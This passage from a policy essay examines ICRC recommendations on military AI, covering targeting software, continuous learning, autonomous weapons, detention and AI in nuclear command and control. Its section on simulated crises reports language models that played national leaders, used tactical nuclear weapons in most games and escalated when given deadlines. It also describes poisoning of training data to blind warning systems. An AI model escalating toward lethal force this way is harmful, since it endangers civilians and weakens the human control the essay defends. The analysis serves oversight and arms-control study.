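This is a good argument that patterns can be evidence. But in the roadside case, the pattern helps to interpret something these men are actually doing, whereas with a phone profile there may be no hostile act to interpret. Long practice also doesn't make a method lawful. Signature strikes, in which American drones attacked unidentified people whose behaviour matched a pattern, drew heavy legal criticism even without machine learning.

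Software also changes how many people a pattern is applied to. The hypothetical profile below detects 90% of fighters and wrongly flags 1% of civilians (20% in the last row).

| People searched | Fighters among them | Fighters flagged | Civilians flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 phone users in a province | 200 | 180 | 1,998 | 8% |
| 100 men seen at an armed group's camp | 50 | 45 | 0 or 1 | 99% |
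| The same 100 men, if the camp's cooks and drivers resemble fighters | 50 | 45 | 10 | 82% |

An analyst usually starts with people already suspected for some other reason, as at the camp. Software makes it easy to search the whole province, where a profile that seemed reliable at the camp flags eleven civilians for every fighter.

An army can still use a prediction to decide where to look. Before attacking a person, a commander could set the prediction aside and ask whether the remaining evidence about that person's own status or conduct would justify the attack. If it wouldn't, the army should keep watching. It will miss some fighters this way, but that is already an accepted consequence of presuming that people are civilians.

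### Systems that keep learning

Zhou and Greipl write that it may be necessary to limit continuous learning, in which a system updates its own model while in use, because it makes the system particularly unpredictable. The ICRC advises re-testing tools that have been modified. Read strictly, this comes close to banning continuous learning, since a targeting tool that changed its own behaviour daily would need a new test every day.

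Users' mistakes may also become training data for a system. In the district described earlier, the recognition software flagged 585 vehicles as military trucks, but 495 were civilian. Suppose a hurried reviewer approves 97% of both kinds, and the software treats each approval as confirmation. It gains 567 new examples of military trucks, 480 of which are actually civilian vehicles. The next version will probably flag more civilian vehicles, and the reviewer will see nothing unusual because she has approved similar ones before. An enemy could exploit this by staging misleading examples.

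Engineers can prevent this by freezing the model. The system may record new data during operations, but people check the labels, retrain the model separately and test it before release. However, a frozen model becomes outdated as the enemy adapts. An army might reasonably accept continuous learning in software that predicts when an engine will need new parts, because mechanics can inspect the engine. In targeting, an outdated model with known weaknesses seems safer than a newer, untested one, provided that users know when the older model was last updated.

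### No direct feed into weapons that attack people

An autonomous weapon compares its sensor readings with a target profile, which is a general description of what to attack, such as a shape or a heat signature. The ICRC's tenth recommendation is that AI decision-support systems must not generate target profiles or recommendations that feed directly into weapons designed or used to attack people without further human intervention.

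Suppose a program studies drone video and derives the profile "adult carrying a long object". Fifty armed drones then use that profile to search a valley, where a farmer with a hoe might fit it. With ordinary decision support, an analyst could look at the farmer before anyone fired. If the program passes its profile straight to the drones, nobody checks the profile or the farmer, and all fifty drones use the same faulty profile.

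Even an accurate profile can fail because a person's legal status may change within seconds. The ICRC gives the example of one soldier who lays down his weapon to surrender and another who is about to shoulder his and fire, whose movements might look similar to a sensor. A wounded soldier might lie still, gesture incoherently or crawl towards the enemy's lines for help. The ICRC believes that an army using large numbers of weapons that couldn't recognise such people might violate the rule against denying quarter, which forbids fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors.

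The recommendation doesn't define "directly", so an army might claim that the feed is indirect because an officer presses a button to upload the profile. But an officer who approves a profile doesn't know who will match it hours later. Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* argues that human input at earlier stages cannot replace control at the point of use. To respect the purpose of the restriction, a person would have to approve the attack on each individual after looking at that individual.

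### Detention

Armed forces may use AI to help decide whom to detain and to run detention facilities. The ICRC accepts that AI could help them comply with the law, but holds that only human authorities can properly decide whether to detain someone and for how long. Those decisions involve the person's age, health and other circumstances. States must ensure that AI doesn't worsen detainees' treatment or conditions.

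The argument against prediction is less decisive for internment than for attacks. The Fourth Geneva Convention lets an occupying power intern civilians for imperative reasons of security, so the authorities have to consider what a person might do if free. The Convention also calls for a review every six months if possible. The authorities can correct a mistake by releasing the person, although he may have lost years by then.

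Reviewers will find it difficult to tell whether the software's predictions are accurate. Suppose an army releases the 40 detainees out of 100 whom the software rates safest, and two of them return to fighting. The army does not learn how many of the other 60 would have fought again if released, and the software's record would be the same even if none of them would have.

By speaking to detainees, authorities can learn things that the software doesn't know. A man who receives forty calls a day can explain that he repairs generators and name his customers. The ICRC asks detaining authorities to keep direct contact with detainees because it builds trust, helps staff understand what is happening, reveals problems early and allows them to maintain order without force. A camera system might detect a fight, but a guard who talks to detainees every day may hear beforehand that the water has run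 out.

An army could comply by requiring the officer who decides on detention to meet the person, disclose as much of the evidence as security allows and record the person's answer. Software could still remind staff of overdue reviews or medical appointments, but it shouldn't become a reason to cut the number of guards who speak to detainees.

### How a ranking becomes a strike list

An army can break these restrictions without anyone deciding to. Suppose it has only 20 drones, so it approves a program that ranks 500 people by how useful it would be to watch them. The ranking doesn't need to be very accurate, because if a drone follows the wrong man for an afternoon, the army loses that time and invades his privacy.

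After a few weeks, staff bring the ranking to targeting meetings because it is the most complete list they have. A commander asks what is being done about the top 20. Analysts start preparing target files for those 20 and stop looking for people who aren't on the list. Someone then adds a button that exports the names to the program that assigns weapons. The ranking hasn't changed, so a rule that requires new tests only after software changes would not cover this new use.

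The list is also a poor basis for attacks because it has a top 20 no matter how many of the people on it are fighters. If only five of the 500 people are fighters, at least 15 of the top 20 are civilians, however good the program is. A person's score shows only how they rank against the others, not whether they are a lawful target.

The ICRC asks states to adapt their doctrine and operating procedures to prevent uses that raise the risk of violations. It also warns that software updates or changes in doctrine could turn an existing weapon into an autonomous one. To keep the ranking limited to surveillance, an army could print "for surveillance only" on every page, block exports to weapon-planning software and let the permission to use it expire after six months. Labels are easy to ignore, so auditors should also check where target files come from. If 18 of the last 20 began with the ranking,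 the program has become a targeting tool, and the army should either stop using it that way or test and review it for that purpose.

### A stricter rule for autonomous weapons

A recognition tool that nobody can explain may still be usable for decision support if a careful user checks its output against other sources. Installing the same tool in a weapon that attacks by itself could make that weapon unlawful. The ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that users cannot understand, predict and explain would apply whether the problem comes from the weapon's design or from how an army uses it. The user would have to understand the sensors, the target profile, the likely effects and the risk of error.

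The proposal builds on a customary rule against weapons that an attacker cannot direct at a specific military objective, or whose effects the attacker cannot limit as the law requires. According to the ICRC, using an autonomous weapon whose output the user cannot understand, predict or explain is "tantamount to blind firing".

Decision support can also be unpredictable, as the ICRC acknowledges, but its user judges one known target at a time. Someone who activates an autonomous weapon has to judge every strike it might make over the whole area and time it is active. Suppose a drone hunts army trucks for three hours in an area where 400 vehicles pass, four of them military. If its software wrongly flags 5% of civilian vehicles, it will misidentify about 20. An analyst using the same software for decision support would have 20 false alerts to check, whereas the drone would attack those vehicles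 until it ran out of ammunition.

The ICRC wants further limits on autonomous weapons that remain lawful, so that users have fewer possible outcomes to foresee. Armies could use them only against objects that are military by nature, only where no civilians are present, and with limits on the duration, area and number of attacks. As far as feasible, a person would have to be able to supervise them and switch them off. Many existing systems, such as ship defences against incoming missiles, already work roughly this way. But attacks on military objects can still affect civilians. Laurent Gisel, who heads the ICRC's weapons unit, warns in Head Topics' *Red Cross calls for binding rules on autonomous weapons* that a munition designed to attack enemy radars might strike one on infrastructure that civilians also use.

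Critics could say that this standard is too strict, since no gunner can predict exactly where a shell will land. But a gunner can learn from repeated firing how widely shells scatter, and unlike that scatter, a learned recogniser's error rate depends on details such as what kind of tarpaulin a baker buys. The objection has more force against the ICRC's suggestion that weapons incorporating machine learning are likely to be unpredictable, because a frozen model that recognises warships on the open sea is much easier to predict than one that goes on learning during an attack. The proposed test concerns what a user can foresee, so the warship recogniser might pass, but states would need to agree on how much evidence is enough.

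States have not agreed to a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. In August 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres and ICRC president Mirjana Spoljaric again called for a treaty banning unpredictable and anti-personnel autonomous weapons, according to JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules*. In October, 163 states backed a call in a General Assembly committee to negotiate an instrument. The November review conference in Geneva then gave government experts two years to develop an instrument but left open whether it would be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The conference works by consensus, and Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* names the United States, Russia and Israel among the opponents of the plan for binding rules.

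The ICRC's paper on autonomous weapons excludes decision-support tools, so a treaty based on it probably wouldn't cover target-recognition software whose user approves every target within seconds. If an army doesn't give its analysts time to examine each target, it should hold the software to the stricter standard or slow down. The ICRC argues that using a fast autonomous weapon doesn't excuse skipping precautions that would have been feasible with another weapon. By the same reasoning, an army can't excuse unchecked attacks by saying that its software produces targets faster than its analysts can examine them.

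## Keeping AI out of nuclear command and control

A commander who attacks the wrong truck can stop before attacking another, but nobody can recall a nuclear missile after launch, and the other side may retaliate within the hour. The ICRC wants AI kept out of nuclear command and control entirely, rather than allowed in with better screens or more testing. Several nuclear-armed states have made the much narrower promise that a human will make the decision to use nuclear weapons.

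Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people, procedures and equipment that warn of attack, support nuclear decisions and transmit orders. In a January 2026 commentary for RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, Maÿlis Mennesson and Manoj Harjani use "AI" to mean machine-learning systems, not rule-based ones. Nuclear forces have relied on rule-based computers for decades, and a ban on AI in this sense would leave those computers in place.

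### From a heat flash to a launch order

Early warning starts with infrared satellites that detect the heat of rocket engines. Ground radars pick up the missiles some minutes later. A machine-learning model could help distinguish a missile from a forest fire or a sunlit cloud. But it could also report a launch that never happened, or miss a new type of missile whose exhaust resembles nothing in its training data.

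Officers then assess how many missiles the sensors have found, where they will land, and whether they are part of an attack or a test. Software could merge satellite, radar and intelligence data into one estimate. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) accepts that AI may detect launches well but points out that it may lack the political and military context needed to judge whether a launch is a threat. A merged estimate can also hide that it rests on a single sensor. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, warned that merging data this way "may create false confidence" in information that influences nuclear decisions, according to the Arms Control Association's *Addressing the Growing Threats Posed by AI in Nuclear Operations*.

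Planners match weapons to targets, mostly long before a crisis. AI could recalculate the options within minutes if a missile base is destroyed or a target moves. As with the two bombs in the earlier example, those options may reflect a value judgement that the leader never sees. A table by Alice Saltini of the European Leadership Network, reproduced in ORF's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), lists retaliation planning among the uses that Russian sources favour.

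An AI system that summarises the situation for a leader and recommends a response might leave out the best one, such as waiting ten minutes or telephoning the other side. In Arms Control Today's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), Daryl Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association, a Washington research and advocacy group, fears that commanders under pressure will receive menus of options that neglect creative solutions.

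In communications, AI could route messages around damaged links and detect intruders in the network. If it misclassified a genuine message as an intrusion, it could block an order to stand down. At launch, the last step, crews authenticate the order and carry it out. Software could replace the crews, but then nobody would be there to notice if an order made no sense.

A mistake in early warning can carry through all the later steps, much as the misread tarpaulin led to a bakery being mistaken for a depot. But here the whole sequence may take less than half an hour.

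### How much AI nuclear forces already use

The United States probably already uses AI in ways that the ICRC's rule would forbid. The head of US Strategic Command, which runs the country's nuclear forces, said in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to its mission and helped it interpret vast data streams. The remark, which Kimball quotes in the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), is too general to place the software in any particular part of NC3.

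Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, who have written about AI and nuclear stability since 2024, gave War on the Rocks a calmer account in June 2026. They said the Pentagon was giving nuclear operations lower priority than planning, intelligence analysis and office work in its use of AI, although some work on the cybersecurity of nuclear command, control and communications continued. Agahi describes two projects closer to early warning. In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software to reduce false missile tracks for the US Space Force. In 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced plans for technology that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence data.

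Outsiders know much less about other countries. A February 2026 survey by Lora Saalman of SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, found that China and India had released little official information about their nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), according to the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *E-newsletter of the European Network of Independent Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Think Tanks* (2026). ORF, an Indian think tank, sees little indication that India will automate its system soon. The public evidence doesn't support the Irregular Warfare Center's sweeping claim that fast, opaque systems are "being built and deployed today across all nine nuclear-armed states".

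### Three possible rules

A state that wants to limit AI in NC3 could exclude it completely (as the ICRC proposes), allow it only in support functions, or require only that a human make any decision to use nuclear weapons. States haven't agreed on what counts as support, so the middle column below is only one reasonable version of the second option.

| Part of NC3 | No AI anywhere | AI in support functions only | Human decision, no other limit |
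|---|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Forbidden | Allowed if officers also see the original sensor data | Allowed |
| Assessment | Forbidden | May point out faults and conflicts, but gives no verdict | Allowed |
| Planning | Forbidden | May calculate effects, but doesn't rank options | Allowed |
| Advice to the leader | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Communications | Forbidden | May detect faults and intruders | Allowed |
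| Launch | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed once a leader has decided |

The complete ban is the easiest to explain to a new officer or a supplier. It also prevents the gradual change in use described earlier, in which a ranking meant for surveillance became a strike list. If no AI is allowed into the warning centre, nobody can argue for extending an approved fault detector to estimate the chance of an attack.

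Critics of the rule "no AI in NC3" (nuclear command, control and communications) think it forbids too much. Chris McGuire, who worked on nuclear policy at the State Department and the White House, calls it "profoundly wrong" in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*. He expects AI to be hugely beneficial in early warning and detection, and wants the restriction to apply to the decision to use nuclear weapons.

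But a leader who personally makes that decision may know only what the software has reported about the attack. If a program detects the missiles, estimates their number, classifies the attack as genuine and recommends a response, a leader who approves it has still complied with the rule. The ICRC's objection to human rubber stamps applies with far more force here. Two Soviet cases show what each rule would protect.

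### The false alarm of 1983

On the night of 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker south of Moscow that received data from Soviet early-warning satellites. The computer reported one missile launch from the United States and then four more, and gave the warning its highest reliability rating. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He had little evidence for this, but the satellite system was new and he didn't trust it, ground radars hadn't confirmed the launches, and he reasoned that the Americans would be unlikely to start a war with five missiles. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had triggered the alarm.

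A ban on AI would have made no difference on the night of Petrov's false alarm, because the warning computer followed written rules. Requiring a human decision to launch wouldn't have helped, since the Soviet Union already did so. Petrov's job was to assess warnings, and he had no authority to launch anything. A government could replace him with software and still truthfully say that its leader makes the launch decision, but the leader would then receive a confirmed warning of attack and have a few minutes to respond.

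Of the three rules, only the one that limits computers to support and reserves assessment for people would have protected Petrov's role from every kind of automation, provided it covered software that follows written rules as well as software that learns them. The officer also needs to see the original data and be free to reject the computer's output.

A modern classifier might have recognised the sunlit clouds if its training data had included enough examples, but a new satellite system would have provided few. Petrov's point about the five missiles came from his understanding of how a war would start, which no infrared image contains. A language model could probably produce the same argument today, but it could produce an equally fluent argument that an enemy would use five missiles to kill the leadership before a larger attack.

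The case also shouldn't make anyone too confident in human judgment. Petrov later said he had been far from certain, and another officer might have passed the warning on. An arrangement that depends on the right person being on duty is a poor one, which is a fair argument for seeking technical help.

### Perimeter

The Soviet Union put a system called Perimeter into service in 1985 to guarantee retaliation if an American strike killed its leaders. According to David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand* (2009), the leadership could switch it on in a crisis. If sensors then detected nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and contact with the high command was lost, the authority to launch passed to a few officers in a deep bunker. They could fire command rockets that would fly over the country broadcasting launch orders to the surviving missiles. Soviet designers considered leaving the officers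 out but rejected the idea. Other accounts differ on how much of the system was automatic. A Russian commander said in 2011 that it was still in operation.

Perimeter, like the satellite computer, used written rules, so a ban limited to machine learning wouldn't cover the best-known example of nuclear automation. The third rule is hard to apply to Perimeter. A leader had to switch the system on and officers had to fire the rockets, so humans made decisions at the start and the end. But the leader decided before any attack had happened, and the officers knew little beyond the sensor readings. If an explosion and a broken cable had coincided, the officers would have had no one to ask whether there had been an attack.

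The support-only rule would probably forbid Perimeter because the software determined when launch authority was transferred. All three rules would therefore be better if they were defined by task rather than technology, and barred any program, whether trained on data or written by hand, from confirming an attack, transferring launch authority or issuing an order.

A serious argument for Perimeter is that a leader who is sure the country can retaliate even after a first strike has less reason to launch on a doubtful warning. In Petrov's case, such a leader could have waited to see whether the five missiles landed. Perimeter gave leaders time to think, which is what the ICRC wants from tactical patience. But submarines that can survive a first strike offer much of the same reassurance without relying on sensors to determine whether the government is dead.

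### Better warning and stronger networks

Every false alarm puts someone in Petrov's position, so the best argument for AI in early warning is that it could make false alarms rarer. Agahi describes three ways it could do this. Software could use an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it is a missile, compare the heat signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, and look for odd patterns in sensor readings that suggest a broken instrument.

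Past false alarms give mixed support to these ideas. In June 1980 a faulty computer chip in the American warning system put other digits into messages that normally contained zeros, and displays showed varying numbers of incoming Soviet missiles. Fault-detection software would have helped, but so would a simple written procedure for comparing the displays with the sensors.

In January 1995, Russian radar operators detected a rocket off the coast of Norway that looked like it might be a missile from an American submarine, and President Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was activated. It was a research rocket, and Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the notice never reached the radar crew. A telephone call would have been more useful than a classifier that compared signatures, which might have made matters worse because the rocket did resemble a missile.

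Cybersecurity is a stronger case for an exception to a complete ban. An attacker can use AI to look for weaknesses in a nuclear network whether or not the defender uses it too. A tool that watches for unusual traffic doesn't have to judge anyone's intentions, and technicians can check most of its alerts. Engineers can also give it a copy of the traffic through a one-way link, so that it can raise an alarm but can't disconnect anything. Attackers could still target the tool, and a flood of false intrusion alerts during a crisis could convince officers that an attack had begun. An exception limited to this kind of monitoring still seems reasonable.

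### Rare events and scarce data

No country has ever suffered a nuclear missile attack, so developers have no recording of one, but they can train a model on missile tests, space launches and simulations. Mennesson and Harjani warn that a system that does well in simulations may still struggle in real operations, and that there are few benchmarks to measure it against. An enemy could also corrupt the training data so that the model fails to detect a particular threat, and people might not notice until a crisis.

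Because attacks are so rare, almost every alarm will be false, however accurate the system is. The system therefore needs an extremely low false-alarm rate, which is hard to demonstrate in testing. A government that wants to be 95% sure its software will raise a serious false alarm less than once in 100 years would need to test it on about 300 years of sensor data without getting one. Replaying 20 years of recordings without a false alarm would rule out only rates higher than about once in seven years. The recordings also wouldn't include the unusual military activity of a real crisis, when a false alarm would be most dangerous.

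Armed forces can reduce the risk of false alarms by requiring two kinds of sensor to agree. Suppose satellites and radars each raise one false alarm a year, each alarm lasts ten minutes, and the errors are independent. The two would overlap about once in 26,000 years. Now suppose a single program merges both feeds and, because of its own faults, wrongly reports a confirmed attack once in 50 years. That program may be very good by ordinary standards, but it would falsely confirm an attack hundreds of times as often as the two separate sensors would. Merging the warnings in one program therefore removes most of the protection that came from their independence. The figures are invented, but the conclusion doesn't depend on them much.

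A model could instead process data from only one of the two sensors, and officers would compare the two results themselves. The model could also be allowed to question alarms but not raise them. It might then wrongly dismiss a real attack, which is the failure military planners fear most. For a country whose submarines could retaliate anyway, that would be a much smaller mistake than launching in response to a false alarm.

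### Minutes to decide

A missile fired from another continent takes about 30 minutes to arrive, and one fired from a nearby submarine may take less than half that. Suppose detection and assessment take 8 of the 30 minutes, and transmitting and carrying out an order takes 10, which leaves the leader 12 minutes to decide. If software cuts detection and assessment to 4 minutes, the leader has 16.

Supporters of AI in early warning can reasonably argue that this allows more deliberation, but that depends on how officials use the four minutes. They may check the radar again, or they may expect the leader to decide four minutes sooner. Mennesson and Harjani expect fast outputs to leave less room for deliberation and diplomacy, and warn that operators under pressure may rely too much on recommendations that look objective. General Assembly resolution 80/23, a 2025 text on AI in nuclear systems,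 expresses a similar concern about shorter response times.

Speed is most dangerous when it helps a state strike first. If a model predicts an enemy launch from troop movements and radio traffic, a leader could decide to attack before any missile has left the ground. Satellites can confirm a launch within minutes, but only the attack itself can confirm a prediction. If the leader strikes first, no one will ever learn whether the prediction was right. The earlier argument against attacking a person because of a forecast also applies to attacking a country.

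### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have tested how language models behave when given nuclear weapons in a game. In early 2026 Kenneth Payne of King's College London published *AI Arms and Influence*, a study of GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played a national leader and received intelligence assessments and a list of escalation options, according to the Irregular Warfare Center.

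The models played 21 games against one another or against copies of themselves. In each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, and chose a public signal and an action, which didn't have to match. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 20 of the 21 games (95%), but all-out nuclear attacks were rare. No model surrendered or gave way to its opponent's demands, although some reduced the level of violence. Threats more often led the opponent to escalate than to back down. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in open-ended games but escalated sharply when the game had a deadline.

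*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera et al., 2024) had eight simulated countries interact over 14 turns. All five models tested escalated at times in ways that were hard to predict, and a few runs ended in nuclear strikes.

These results are alarming, but they are weak evidence of how often a real AI adviser would recommend a nuclear attack. The models played leaders, whereas a military system would more likely advise one. They may have treated the exercise as a game, in which giving way means losing. Payne's study had no human players facing the same choices, and strategists in war games sometimes use nuclear weapons too, so there is no obvious baseline for the 95% figure. And 21 games between three models can't represent later models or ones that an army has trained for the task.

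*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China that didn't centre on nuclear weapons. The models and the experts broadly agreed, but they differed in which individual actions they chose. Telling the models that the players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made little difference to the results, which is worrying for anyone who uses a model to predict how a particular foreign leader will react.

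The effect of the deadline is probably the most useful finding for NC3. A developer who tested GPT-5.2 only in open-ended games would have considered it cautious. A real nuclear crisis has a deadline, and nobody can list all the other features that might change a model's advice. That is a good reason to keep language models out of planning and advice, even if their average behaviour improves.

### What nuclear-armed states have promised

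In 2021 the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence recommended restrictions on AI in decisions to use nuclear weapons. McGuire recalls that when he proposed a similar statement at the White House that year, Defense Department officials found it odd and asked why anyone would use AI that way. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration promised to "maintain a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use.

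Britain stated in June 2022 that it would keep human political control of its nuclear weapons at all times, according to the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. That August, the United States, Britain and France submitted a joint paper to a conference on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), committing themselves to human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use.

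The word "informing" makes these promises stronger than they first appear. Petrov's assessment could count as an action that informs the leader, so a state that removed the human officer from that step would arguably break its promise. The state could still give the officer an AI system without breaking the promise. The promises also don't define "critical", and a later government can replace a policy document.

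On 16 November 2024, China and the United States affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", a statement that covers only the decision itself. Pranay Vaddi, who handled arms control at the US National Security Council, told ChinaTalk that he wouldn't call it an agreement, but that getting the same sentence into both governments' accounts of a meeting was a win. He has a point, since China rarely commits itself to anything on nuclear policy, but neither government gave the other a way to check that humans remain in control of the decision.

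A bill introduced in the US Congress in 2023, the Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act, would have barred federal spending on systems that launch nuclear weapons without meaningful human control, but it didn't pass. The defence authorisation act for 2025 states as policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out the president's decision requires positive human action. That statement is more durable than a presidential policy, but it leaves early warning, planning and advice open to AI. In 2026 a Senate panel approved further rules on military AI (*U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, Arms Control Today, 2026), though its approval alone doesn't make them law.

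### General Assembly resolution 80/23

On 1 December 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in nuclear command, control and communications, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). Mexico proposed it, with Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati and Malta among the initial sponsors. The resolution's first operative paragraph "demands" that, until states eliminate nuclear weapons, "human control and oversight is maintained over command, control and communications systems", expressly including those that use AI.

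The second paragraph urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies affirming that these systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons" and explaining how they will put this into practice. It invites them to report voluntarily on their measures, without prejudice to national security. The third paragraph calls for common understandings and confidence-building measures, and the fourth puts the subject on the Assembly's agenda for 2026.

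The resolution accepts that states may put AI into NC3 and calls for human control over the result, so it doesn't adopt the ICRC's position. It goes further than the sentence China and the United States agreed on because it covers the whole system and calls for published rules. General Assembly resolutions of this kind aren't legally binding, despite the word "demands".

The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. None of the nine nuclear-armed states voted in favour. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists six of them as opponents (the United States, Russia, Britain, France, North Korea and Israel), along with Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. China, India and Pakistan abstained.

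Mennesson and Harjani summarise the objections to the resolution. Russia thought it premature for the Assembly to discuss the subject before the nuclear-weapon states had done so among themselves. The United States, Britain and France objected that the text didn't reflect the potential benefits of AI for NC3, and China's reasoning was similar. Pakistan said the resolution didn't account for risks outside NC3, or for differences in how nuclear-armed states manage their systems and how much they disclose.

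The three Western states voted against a resolution whose central demand resembles their own 2022 commitment. Their stated reason is less convincing because the resolution doesn't ban AI. They may have been more concerned about the request to publish their rules, or about letting states without nuclear weapons set the terms. Mennesson and Harjani suspect the second, since even a non-binding resolution can create expectations.

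### Diplomacy in 2026

The NPT, which has 191 parties including five nuclear-weapon states, held its review conference in New York in April and May 2026. The second draft of the outcome document called for the "full and effective maintenance at all times of human control" over nuclear weapons. Elbahtimy reported in *One Day To Go* that the third draft removed this call and mentioned only discussions on the risks and benefits of emerging technologies. According to InDepthNews, only Russia had opposed the language on AI in earlier drafts.

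The conference then became the third review conference in a row to end without an agreed document. According to Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), the conference's president named a sentence about Iran's nuclear programme as a very important reason. AI didn't cause the failure, but the drafts show that even if the dispute over Iran had been settled, the final text would have contained no promise of human control.

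In October 2026, India told the General Assembly's disarmament committee it supported the principle that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, according to The Tribune's *India says decision to use nuclear weapons must stay with humans*. India had abstained on resolution 80/23 a year earlier. The 2026 statement commits India to the narrowest of the three rules, but India did not say whether AI may assess a warning.

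On 4 December the parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons called on nuclear-armed states to ensure human control of their weapons. They mentioned the risks of AI in early warning, according to The Straits Times' *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the meeting.

The United States and China still haven't turned their 2024 statement into a published set of rules. Kimball wrote in September 2026 that nuclear-weapon states had failed to hold sustained discussions on how each would put human control into practice. He wants them to first make a formal commitment, ideally a binding one, and then hold technical talks on "firebreaks", automatic barriers in command systems that would block AI-enabled actions leading to nuclear escalation. A firebreak could be as simple as a network that physically can't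 carry a message from a planning program to a missile base.

### Verifying an exclusion

Arms inspectors have traditionally counted physical objects. Under New START, the last treaty limiting the American and Russian arsenals, they could visit a base and check how many warheads a missile carried. That treaty expired in early 2026. Software is much harder to inspect because an operator can copy it in seconds, hide it on an ordinary computer or install it after the inspectors leave. A state also has good reason to refuse inspection, because anyone who reads the code of its warning system may learn how to fool that system.

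Launch is the easiest part to check. A state could show inspectors that two people must turn separate keys, placed too far apart for one person to turn both, and that no cable bypasses them. Inspectors could also watch an exercise from start to finish. They still couldn't be sure that the same equipment was in use everywhere.

Inspectors could record a digital fingerprint of software that states agree to allow. This is a short code calculated from the program, and it changes if anyone alters the program. If the fingerprint matched on a later visit, that would prove the program was the same without revealing how it worked. It would show that the program contained no AI only if inspectors had established this on the first visit, and it wouldn't rule out a second program running elsewhere.

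Verifying that AI isn't used for assessment and advice is almost impossible. An officer could consult a language model on a laptop, and satellites couldn't detect it. Governments could exchange descriptions of each post that a human must fill, the data that person sees and the time allowed. Former officials and leaked documents might later expose a lie. These measures would build some confidence, but they wouldn't detect cheating by a determined government.

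A state can benefit from restricting AI in its own nuclear command system without verifying what its rival does. Keeping an unreliable model out of its warning centre makes it less likely to start a war by mistake, whatever the rival does, whereas giving up missiles may weaken it if the rival secretly keeps its own. This argument fails if leaders believe that AI would give them a decisive advantage in speed. It is strongest for AI used in assessment and advice, where verification is weakest, so unilateral restraint is more promising there than a treaty.

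### Sensors and weapons outside the rule

Even if a ban on AI in NC3 were perfectly observed, AI could still affect a nuclear decision in several ways. The satellites that watch for nuclear missiles also track conventional ones. An army could use AI to analyse their data for missile defence, which isn't part of NC3, and the result could appear on a screen in the nuclear command post. AI output could also reach leaders through intelligence summaries. A president's adviser may say that the enemy is dispersing its missile launchers without knowing that the claim came from an AI recognition tool.

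Commanders could require staff to mark any AI-derived information that enters a nuclear discussion and to show the original observation next to it. This rule would be hard to enforce if most intelligence had already passed through an AI tool, but it would at least stop an officer from counting the same output twice, once as a satellite warning and once as an intelligence report.

Conventional systems can also threaten the nuclear weapons themselves. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, treat the ability to retaliate after a first strike and AI-enabled non-nuclear weapons as areas of risk alongside NC3. Suppose a country relies on four submarines, and its enemy has a 50% chance of locating each. If the chances are independent, the enemy will find all four about 6% of the time. If AI analysis of ocean sensors raises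 the chance for each submarine to 90%, the enemy will find all four about 66% of the time. The country might then decide to launch at the first warning, before it loses its submarines. Its enemy would have caused this without putting AI into any nuclear system. Fear of such tracking could have the same effect even if the tracking didn't work.

Another danger, Kimball warns, is that autonomous weapons or AI-generated target plans could lead to a conventional attack on nuclear-related sites and provoke nuclear retaliation. He writes that India struck nuclear-related infrastructure in its 2025 war with Pakistan, though India's air force denied hitting Kirana Hills, a site associated with Pakistan's nuclear programme. The episode shows how quickly a conventional air campaign can come close to nuclear forces, but it isn't evidence that AI chose a target.

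A target-recognition tool might label a nuclear command post as a military headquarters and rank it highly because so many messages pass through it. An army could prevent this by putting its opponent's known nuclear command posts, early-warning radars and missile storage sites on a no-strike list that the software can't override. The opponent may keep some locations secret, and some of these sites also serve conventional forces. Commanders would object to sparing a radar that guides missiles at their aircraft, but they should at least have to decide themselves whether to strike it, with someone present who knows its nuclear role.

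Kimball also wants nuclear-armed states to abandon plans for prompt retaliation. Since 1998, India has sponsored a General Assembly resolution calling for nuclear weapons to be taken off high alert. Both proposals would reduce the harm from a false warning, whether it came from a learned model, a written rule or a reflection off a cloud, though neither mentions software. A leader who doesn't have to respond within minutes can wait for a second radar to check the warning, or until the missiles should have landed.

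## Which rules bind armed forces and their suppliers

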